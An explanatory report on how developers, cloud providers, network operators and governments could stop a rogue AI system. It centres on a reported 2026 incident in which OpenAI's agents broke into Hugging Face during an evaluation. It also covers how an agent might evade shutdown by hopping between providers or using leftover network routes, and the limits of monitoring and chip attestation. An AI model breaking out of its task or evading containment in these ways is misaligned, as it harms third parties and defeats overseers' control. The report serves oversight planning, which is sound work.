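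OpenAI is more optimistic. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so the test was easier than a new incident would be. OpenAI has also expanded what it monitors, which is a more straightforward improvement. Before July, it monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents in this way, but not the evaluations involved in the break-in. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

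The procedure still depends on people. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says it requires an immediate pause once the 30 minutes are up, but OpenAI's wording, "expected to pause", leaves the decision to its staff. The company is building a backstop that would end an evaluation if the people paged didn't respond within a short time. It is also working on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which could have helped responders on 19 July.

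OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", which it eventually aims to use in severe cases, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Internal evaluations are a good place to start using automatic shutdown, because a false alarm there wastes some computing time and inconveniences a few researchers. An automatic switch on a model with hundreds of millions of users would need a much lower false alarm rate, or a milder first step than shutdown.

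### The incentive to wait

A developer that can stop a model may still prefer not to. O'Brien and colleagues note that a correction can damage the developer's reputation, reduce its revenue and expose it to legal claims, and that a competitor that takes fewer precautions may overtake it. Customers also come to depend on a model, so withdrawing it tends to become more disruptive the longer it has been on sale.

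Safety work uses computing power and delays research even when nobody shuts anything down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. After the break-in, the company stopped its research models from running code or using tools with internet access until it had checked each type of work. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

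Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues against one developer stopping alone. If one developer paused while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever competitors did. The current version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

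Developers may worry that a pause would let a careless rival shape the future of AI. This is a reasonable concern if development stops for months, though a company with a lot of revenue at stake also has a financial reason to raise it. The argument is weak in an emergency, because suspending one model for an afternoon or blocking a few hundred accounts won't give a rival that much influence. It becomes stronger if the investigation takes a long time or the developer can't fix the fault without retraining the model.

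OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice. Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI announced its pause after a public break-in, while Congress was asking questions, and California has since sued it over the incident. A developer that discovers a problem privately faces much less pressure, and outsiders may never learn that it decided to carry on.

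O'Brien and colleagues suggest ways to make the decision easier. Contracts can allow the developer to restrict the service, which reduces the legal risk. Customers can arrange a fallback, so that a hospital or power company doesn't lose an essential system when the model goes offline. A shared industry standard for when to act would reduce the disadvantage of acting first. These suggestions date from 2023, as does the advice to decide beforehand who has the authority to act, but OpenAI was still clarifying who could stop a run, and who could approve restarting it, after July 2026.

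### Copies out of reach

Even a vigilant and willing developer can correct only the copies of a model that it controls. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights because the restrictions they describe would be "largely unenforceable" on such models.

Some business partners legitimately hold a model's weights so that they can offer it to their own customers, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to handle these arrangements carefully. If the partner runs the servers, the developer may have to ask it to suspend an account or stop the model. The contract can give the developer the right to demand this, but in an emergency the developer also needs someone at the partner who will answer the phone and has permission to act.

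## Suspension by cloud providers and network operators

When a developer can't or won't stop a model, the cloud provider whose machines it runs on often can. The provider can close the account without the developer's help, whether the customer is the developer, a thief with a copy of the weights, or a business whose account an agent has taken over. Network operators can take the cruder step of cutting a whole site off from the internet.

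### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares cloud providers to banks. Governments make banks check who their customers are, keep records and block some transactions, because supervising banks is easier than supervising everyone who moves money. Heim and colleagues think governments could use cloud providers in a similar way, since few companies rent out enough chips for frontier AI and those companies already know a good deal about their customers.

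| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Which machines the customer rents, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | At some providers | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
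| The customer's programs, data and models | No, by design | No need to |

A provider can probably tell from the middle rows whether a customer is training a large model or running one for many users. Software that classified AI jobs by their effect on the hardware was right 95 percent of the time on one research dataset. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are messier, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

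These methods work best on very large training runs. They are much less useful for finding a finished model, because a copy running on a single server would look like many other customers' work. An agent that sends its requests to a model hosted elsewhere needs only an ordinary rented server with no AI chips, so someone will usually have to tell the provider which account to close.

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. But they found that a provider couldn't cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a customer runs ten models and one is dangerous, the provider has to ask the customer which machines to stop, or stop them all. A cloud company can, however, withdraw a single model that it offers through its own service, because it knows which model it is running.

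### What a suspension does

Cloud contracts give providers broad grounds to suspend customers. Under its June 2026 customer agreement, Amazon Web Services (AWS) can suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else. It can also do so for possible fraud or a serious breach of the agreement. An agent breaking into other companies' networks would probably meet all three conditions. A sample Oracle clause collected by Law Insider allows suspension for a significant security threat or an illegal act, with advance notice when practicable.

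AWS normally gives 30 days' notice before it ends a contract for its own reasons, but it can end one immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", and the wording doesn't require a court order. But AWS promises not to look at a customer's files except as needed to run the service or comply with the law or a binding government order. An official with a mistaken or malicious suspicion might therefore find it easier to get a customer cut off than to get the suspicion checked.

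The effect of suspension on the machines depends on the provider. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe a fairly complete stop, in which running work shuts down, users lose access, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* describes a less complete stop on its Azure cloud. Disabling a subscription releases the customer's virtual machines and makes storage read-only, but the customer can still retrieve stored files until Microsoft deletes them 1 to 90 days later.

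Leaving stored files accessible during a suspension is reasonable when a customer has forgotten to pay a bill. If the files include the weights of a dangerous model, the provider would also have to block access to the storage, or the customer could take the weights elsewhere. Deleting the files immediately would remove one copy of the weights, but it might destroy evidence or cost a wrongly suspended customer years of work, so it would usually be better to lock the files and keep them.

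Suspending one customer needn't affect others on the same equipment. Cloud providers often use software to divide one physical computer into several virtual machines, each rented to a different customer. Closing an account stops only that customer's virtual machines, whereas switching off the physical computer would stop everyone's. Heim and colleagues also mention milder steps than suspension, such as stopping a single job or reducing the computing power a customer can use while someone investigates.

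### Checking who the customer is

Closing an account achieves little if the same person can open another under a new name. In January 2024 the US government proposed to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would also have made foreign resellers run the same checks, required reports of large AI training runs, and allowed special measures against particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.)

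The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the one on identity checks in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was the basis for the reports on training, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the proposal. Even if it had, the checks would not have covered American customers.

A newer rule covers some of the same companies through export controls. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a US licence if a data centre anywhere will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing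 performance", an official measure of chip power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. It isn't an emergency measure. A customer could also run many copies of a frontier model on far fewer than 760 chips.

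A more basic weakness is that identity checks establish who opened an account, not who is using it now. In the invented cyber operations case, the agent created its credentials under a real firm's verified account, so a check would have found nothing wrong. Resale causes a similar problem, because the provider may know only the reseller. Under a sample contract for resold AWS accounts, also from Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS notifies the reseller of a suspension, and the reseller has to tell the customer. AWS can still stop the machines at once, but finding out who was using them takes longer.

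### Parler, Nayara and an Israeli military unit

Three well-documented suspensions show how long the process takes and who gets to question it. None involved a rogue AI system.

On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS gave the social network Parler formal notice that it would suspend the site at 11:59 the following night. Parler was popular with Trump's supporters and claimed 15 million accounts. AWS said that Parler could not control posts inciting violence and that it had been raising the problem with the company for weeks. Parler went offline overnight and sued AWS the next morning.

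The court heard the case on 14 January and a week later refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington pointed to the next clause, which let AWS suspend or terminate immediately, and noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired to help Twitter. The judge found the evidence "dwindlingly slight", partly because AWS didn't yet host Twitter's main service. So Parler got an independent review, but was offline for ten days before the decision. By then it had a bare-bones website through a Russian-owned company, according to Rosenblatt's *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (2021).

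Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy's email and Teams messaging after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company on 18 July 2025. Nayara is an Indian oil company, partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, with about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Sources quoted by Business Recorder said the cutoff happened on 22 July, while Rediff (2025) put it on 28 July. The earlier date is more plausible, because by the 28th Nayara had already petitioned the Delhi High Court and the court had issued notice to Microsoft.

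Nayara complained that the suspension was abrupt and rested only on Microsoft's own reading of the sanctions. It switched to an Indian email service, which couldn't recover Nayara's old messages, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, before the court hearing, and Nayara withdrew its case, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. If the earlier date is right, the outage lasted about eight days. Because Nayara withdrew, the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

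An American company disabled the office systems of Nayara, an important Indian business, because of European law, which shows how far a provider's power to suspend service extends. The company quickly restored service under legal pressure, which was good for Nayara. In an AI emergency, the same pressure could persuade a provider to restart a dangerous system before anyone had finished investigating it.

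Microsoft was much slower with the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported allegations that an army unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it told its staff that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). The suspension was narrow, since Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Microsoft had discussed the decision with the defence ministry, and no review other than Microsoft's own was reported.

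Microsoft's president, Smith, explained part of the delay in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company never opened the customer's files and relied on its own business records, including accounts and emails. Those records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but the Guardian's sources knew things that Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at.

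By then, the suspension may have been too late to matter much. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer them to AWS, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The public scrutiny that made Microsoft act also warned the customer. Someone holding a dangerous model could also move it if warned, so a provider with good evidence should probably suspend first and investigate afterwards.

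In all three cases, most of the delay seems to have come from deciding what to do. Providers can shut off an account quickly once someone with authority tells them to. The cases are a less reliable guide to how providers would treat an AI developer, which might be one of their largest customers.

### Fast suspensions and innocent customers

Providers can suspend customers faster by letting software make the decision, and some already have. 9to5Google reported that one business's entire system went offline when Google's automatic fraud checks suspended its account. Google threatened to delete the project unless the customer resolved the problem within three business days. After complaints, Google stopped automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who pay by invoice or similar means, and introduced a delay for other established customers.

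Suspensions after a theft are particularly relevant to AI agents, because suspending a hijacked account also affects the victim who owns it. In *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse* (2026), an independent developer describes accidentally publishing the key to a Google AI account. Thieves ran up about $1,924 in charges overnight, when the normal bill was at most $5 a day, and Google suspended the project. *Suspended Google Cloud Project* (fernandoredondo, 2026) reports that another customer's suspension for suspected key misuse locked out about 1,200 paying users, many of them students preparing for exams. An appeal had gone unanswered for nine days, although Google promises a reply within two business days.

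These descriptions come from the customers and may leave things out. Google may also have been right to stop the misuse in both cases. But a stolen key doesn't always require suspending everything its owner runs. Cancelling the key and stopping any machines the thief started would often be enough, if the provider can tell those machines from the owner's. If it can't, a complete suspension for a few hours is easier to defend than one that lasts nine days because nobody has read the appeal.

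### Cutting a site's network connections

A colocation customer owns its machines, so there is no cloud account to suspend. The colocation company can still unplug the customer's network cables. This is fast and leaves other tenants online, but the company has to believe the warning and be willing to act against a paying customer. If it refuses or cannot be reached, responders have to isolate the site from outside.

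They would need several kinds of company to cooperate:

- Transit providers are carriers that sell a site a connection to the rest of the internet. Large sites usually buy from more than one, so that a broken cable doesn't take them offline. Each would have to stop carrying the site's traffic.
- Any internet exchange that serves the site would have to disconnect it.
- The colocation company controls the cables inside its building, including private links between tenants or to another site. Outsiders may not know these links exist, so isolating a site completely is difficult without the company's help.

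An attempt to disconnect an AI system can fail if it misses even one connection, because the internet reroutes traffic automatically. Networks continually exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and when a route disappears, routers switch to another, often within minutes. Engineers designed the internet this way to survive accidents, and rerouting works just as well when officials cut cables on purpose. The remaining connection may be slow, but an agent can do a lot of harm with short commands and stolen passwords, which need very little capacity.

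Compelled disconnection, the fifth step on the ladder that Colgan and colleagues describe, is easy to get wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has ten connections and responders have an independent 95 percent chance of closing each one. They would close all ten only about 60 percent of the time. They also need a way to check that the site is fully disconnected, because a site that has stopped responding at its usual addresses may still have a connection that nobody is monitoring.

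Even complete isolation leaves the machines running, so a model could still damage whatever it can reach inside the building, but it couldn't attack anyone outside or copy itself to another site. Isolation also preserves evidence, and engineers can reverse it quickly if the alarm was false. It works well against a hacking agent as long as responders can isolate only one customer, since disconnecting a shared building would take every other tenant offline too.

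Isolating a large cloud company from outside would be even harder, because such companies run private networks between their own data centres. Responders would need the company's cooperation, and a company willing to cooperate could simply close the account.

### When the provider is the developer, or is abroad

Some developers own the data centres their models run in. Google, for example, is both a leading developer and a cloud provider, so no separate provider can suspend the models it runs itself. Other developers depend on cloud companies that have invested in them, as Anthropic does with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress. They suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, which would help expose a cover-up but wouldn't give anyone else a way to stop the machines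 immediately.

An American cloud provider can close its customers' accounts in any country, as happened to Nayara, but it has no control over a foreign competitor's machines. Parler found a Russian-owned host within days, though it only needed a simple website. A large AI service would have more trouble finding enough chips at short notice. A single copy of a model needs far fewer, so after one provider suspends service, the model may simply run on another company's machines unless several providers act together or a court has jurisdiction over the new host.

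## Joint action by companies and governments

An agent can spread its work over several companies. It might use one developer's model, rent servers from two cloud providers and send messages through an email account with another company. If the companies learn about the agent one at a time, each closes the agent's account and the agent moves to another provider. Suppose the agent needs two hours to set up with a new provider, and a warning takes six hours to get from one provider to the next. The agent would then work for four of every six hours until it ran out of hosts. If all the providers closed its accounts at the same time, it would have nowhere to restart.

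Closing everything at once takes preparation. Someone has to raise an alarm that reaches every company involved, and each company needs enough evidence to confirm it, because a hoax could otherwise take an innocent business offline everywhere. The companies must agree in advance who does what and know whom to call outside working hours. They also need a rule for resuming service, because an agent could return through a provider that restores its account while others are still deleting copies of it.

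In July 2026 there was no shared alarm, and OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to realise that its own agents were responsible. Other warnings took much longer. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently without success. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce saw similarities to OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

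### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for joint action covers the development of new models. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed it in 2023 and called it "coordinated pausing". It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
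4. Researchers investigate the capability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, assessed how risky these versions would be under American competition law.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk |
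|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each developer deciding for itself | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A formal commitment to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still significant |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Mostly disappears |

Voluntary pauses have a poor record. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow. Anthropic has since said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

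Coordinated pausing would provide an alarm and a rule for resuming, both of which responders also need in an emergency. But a pause in development would not affect copies that are already running. The scheme also depends on developers being able to test dangerous models safely, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

### What companies and governments share now

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have told each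 other about security flaws and shared safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

The Frontier Model Forum's membership is useful in an emergency because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the largest American cloud businesses. But the agreement doesn't commit anyone to shut anything down. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats sharing information, reporting incidents to the authorities and responding to them as separate jobs. Members may use what they learn to prepare their response plans, but the Forum expects the affected developer's staff to lead the response. The Forum also warns that an institution that can receive reports may be unable to act on them.

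In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and bring in other frontier companies. Its members did not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. Outsiders also can't judge how quickly a warning would reach the members, because very few details of the mechanism are public (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

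Governments have contacts at the companies but few arrangements for handling an emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, a dedicated response unit and regular drills. Several countries now have AI safety or security institutes, government bodies that test models, and some of these institutes have agreements with leading developers. The institutes mostly do research and give advice, so a developer could warn one without reaching anyone who can order a shutdown.

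The 2026 incidents have led to joint statements and plans. In late July technology companies announced a joint safety initiative (Broderick (2026), *Tech giants have announced a new AI safety initiative*). A month later more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter urging businesses and governments to work together to defend themselves against AI-related cyber threats (Slashdot (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action*). During the containment in July, however, each company acted alone.

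### Lessons from botnets

Police and technology companies have experience shutting down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. These shutdowns are the closest working precedent for stopping software that runs on many people's machines in many countries.

Emotet was one of the largest. It spread through malicious email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. German police began investigating it in August 2018. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, took control of its several hundred servers and redirected infected computers to servers run by the police. That April, the police sent those computers an update that removed Emotet. It was back by mid-November, about ten months after the takeover, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot,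 began installing it on machines they had already infected.

GameOver Zeus was harder to attack because infected computers passed instructions to one another, leaving no central server to seize. In 2014 the FBI led an operation with police in more than ten countries, security companies and researchers. With court approval, they cut the criminals' connection to the network and redirected its traffic. British police told people they had about two weeks to clean their computers before the criminals might regain control. A new version appeared within six weeks, but its operators had to start building a new network.

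Both operations worked because the participants prepared quietly and then acted together. Neither had a permanent effect, partly because people who knew how to rebuild the networks remained free. An AI agent could be easier to find than a botnet, because a copy of a frontier model needs a server full of expensive chips, while a botnet can use almost any home computer. But a capable agent might notice the preparations and move, whereas botnet software mostly follows instructions. Responders also won't have two years to study a new agent, so they would have to arrange contacts, contracts and drills before they know which agent they need to stop.

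### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has tested how American officials and analysts might handle a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which was run four times over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

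In the first round, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are starting to take over factories.

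Uncertainty about who was behind the attack held up the first round, because the best response to one culprit would be a terrible response to another. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

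Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is the most relevant of these for stopping an AI system, because responders can do it before identifying the culprit and reverse it if they were wrong.

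In every run, once participants knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down selected machines, but thought the government had little ability to do so and would need help from the companies that built and ran them. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI agents might have compromised the telephone and internet systems that everyone would use to coordinate.

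The exercise can't show whether any of these measures would work, because participants only discussed them. The scenario was also extreme, and participants were told the culprit's identity after a week, when real investigators might still not know it. But the problem the exercise revealed is realistic, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work in a far smaller attack.

### Crisis channels between states

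All four groups wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before it was needed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, recommends similar channels for governments generally and compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A government could use one to say that an attack from its territory was an accident, or to ask another government to isolate a data centre.

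Wilkinson and colleagues also want direct contacts between technical experts, joint investigations to establish who or what caused an incident, and agreements drafted in advance so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch. They cite the 2016 deal to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which governments concluded relatively quickly because a full draft had existed for years. They want companies to agree on thresholds for shutting down models or distributing fixes together.

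Wilkinson and colleagues propose rapid-response teams for work on the ground, made up of experts from several countries and hosted by the network of AI safety institutes. They consider a team of allies the most feasible start, because allies already share intelligence. This is realistic, but it would leave out China, the country the RAND participants most wanted to reach. A hotline would partly fill that gap, but whoever received a warning would still have to believe it and have the power to act on it.

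The paper is mainly about what governments could build after a crisis, and it is pessimistic about what they will agree to before one. It predicts that binding global rules on preventing escalation by autonomous systems are decades away at best. A phone line and a list of contacts would need much less agreement.

### The competition law objection

Competition law is the main legal obstacle to joint action by companies, because it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what is called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

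Felstead argues that a court could treat a formal pausing agreement this way. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that such bidding would endanger the public. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also evidence of an agreement.

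Companies that slow down together risk being sued. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to do so, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

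A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Companies asked Congress and regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have been consulting on new guidelines for collaboration since February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

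Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to pause, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

The objection is much stronger against a long slowdown than against an emergency response. If companies share evidence of an attack and each then decides separately to close the attacker's accounts, they haven't agreed to sell less of anything, though their lawyers may still hesitate. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that in-house lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security. In a fast-moving incident, a day of legal review could do as much harm as a refusal, so companies would benefit from having an emergency plan reviewed beforehand.

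### Cartels and blacklists

Regulators have good reasons to be suspicious. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Established AI developers could choose a test that a newcomer's model was sure to fail, or call for a pause just before a rival's launch. An independent auditor would make this harder, provided those developers didn't choose and pay the auditor. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use shared information should help too, though outsiders can't easily check whether members follow them.

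Joint action against customers has a different danger. When Amazon's cloud business dropped the social network Parler, Parler needed about a month to get its full service running with another host. If every provider acted on the same warning, a wrongly accused customer could not switch to another provider and might never learn who had accused it. Competition law can also prohibit companies from jointly refusing to deal with someone, which lawyers call a group boycott.

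Providers could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence behind a warning and letting each company make its own decision. They could also tell the customer what the accusation was and offer a single place to appeal. But independent decisions take longer, and one unconvinced provider might be enough to keep an agent running. As a compromise, providers could jointly suspend an account on limited evidence and lock its files without deleting them. They would restore service automatically after 72 hours unless the companies that raised the alarm had produced stronger evidence.

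## Remote attestation and finding the chips

Before anyone can suspend an account, disconnect a site or cut its power, they have to know which machines to act on. Remote attestation doesn't stop anything by itself, but it can help identify those machines. A chip sends a signed statement about what it is and what software controls it, and another party checks the statement without visiting the site. Adding a timing check also gives that party a rough idea of where the chip is.

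### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation relies on digital signatures. Each signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may see. Software uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine but can't realistically forge one. A chipmaker stores a different private key in each chip and issues a certificate, signed with its own key, confirming that the matching public key belongs to a real chip.

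A developer's question on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the sequence for the company's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100:

1. The verifier, meaning whoever is doing the check, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip measures its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and related settings. A measurement is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code.
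3. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it with its private key.
4. The verifier checks that the chip's certificate comes from the manufacturer and is still valid, then checks the signature.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of known good values.

The random number prevents anyone from recording a good report and sending it again later, because an old report would contain the wrong number.

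A valid attestation reply shows that something holding a genuine chip's key has just answered, and that the chip's firmware matched an approved version. It doesn't show what the chip is computing. A chip could pass whether it was running a hospital's chatbot or an agent breaking into the hospital's network.

Intel offers a service that checks both a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor and the Nvidia chip attached to it. In principle, the measurements could also cover the file of weights, so that a verifier could recognise a particular model. But retraining a model even slightly changes its measurement, so a list of banned models would be nearly useless. A list of approved models would work better, though someone would have to approve every new version. Even then, the verifier wouldn't know what people were asking an approved model to do.

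Companies developed remote attestation for settings where the machine's owner has a reason to cooperate. A bank, for example, can use it to check a rented machine before sending confidential data, and the owner wants to pass because it wants the bank's business. In an emergency, an outsider would be checking a machine whose operator may not want to cooperate.

### Estimating distance from delay

To estimate where a chip is, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, and the signal has to go there and back, so

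distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip through fibre puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km for the same 10-millisecond reply.

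Delay gives only an upper bound on a chip's distance. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, because cables take indirect routes, busy equipment holds data up, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate, and a chip next door to the landmark could take 45 milliseconds to reply over a bad connection.

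Using several landmarks narrows the area. If the Singapore server gets its reply in 10 milliseconds and a server in Bangkok, about 1,400 km away, gets one in 6, the chip must be within 1,000 km of Singapore and 600 km of Bangkok. Those two circles overlap in an area about 740 km long and 200 km wide. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements like this, but calls network-based checks "not sufficient on their own". Real connections are slower than the ideal, which makes the overlap larger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the typical precision as country-level, although a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely.

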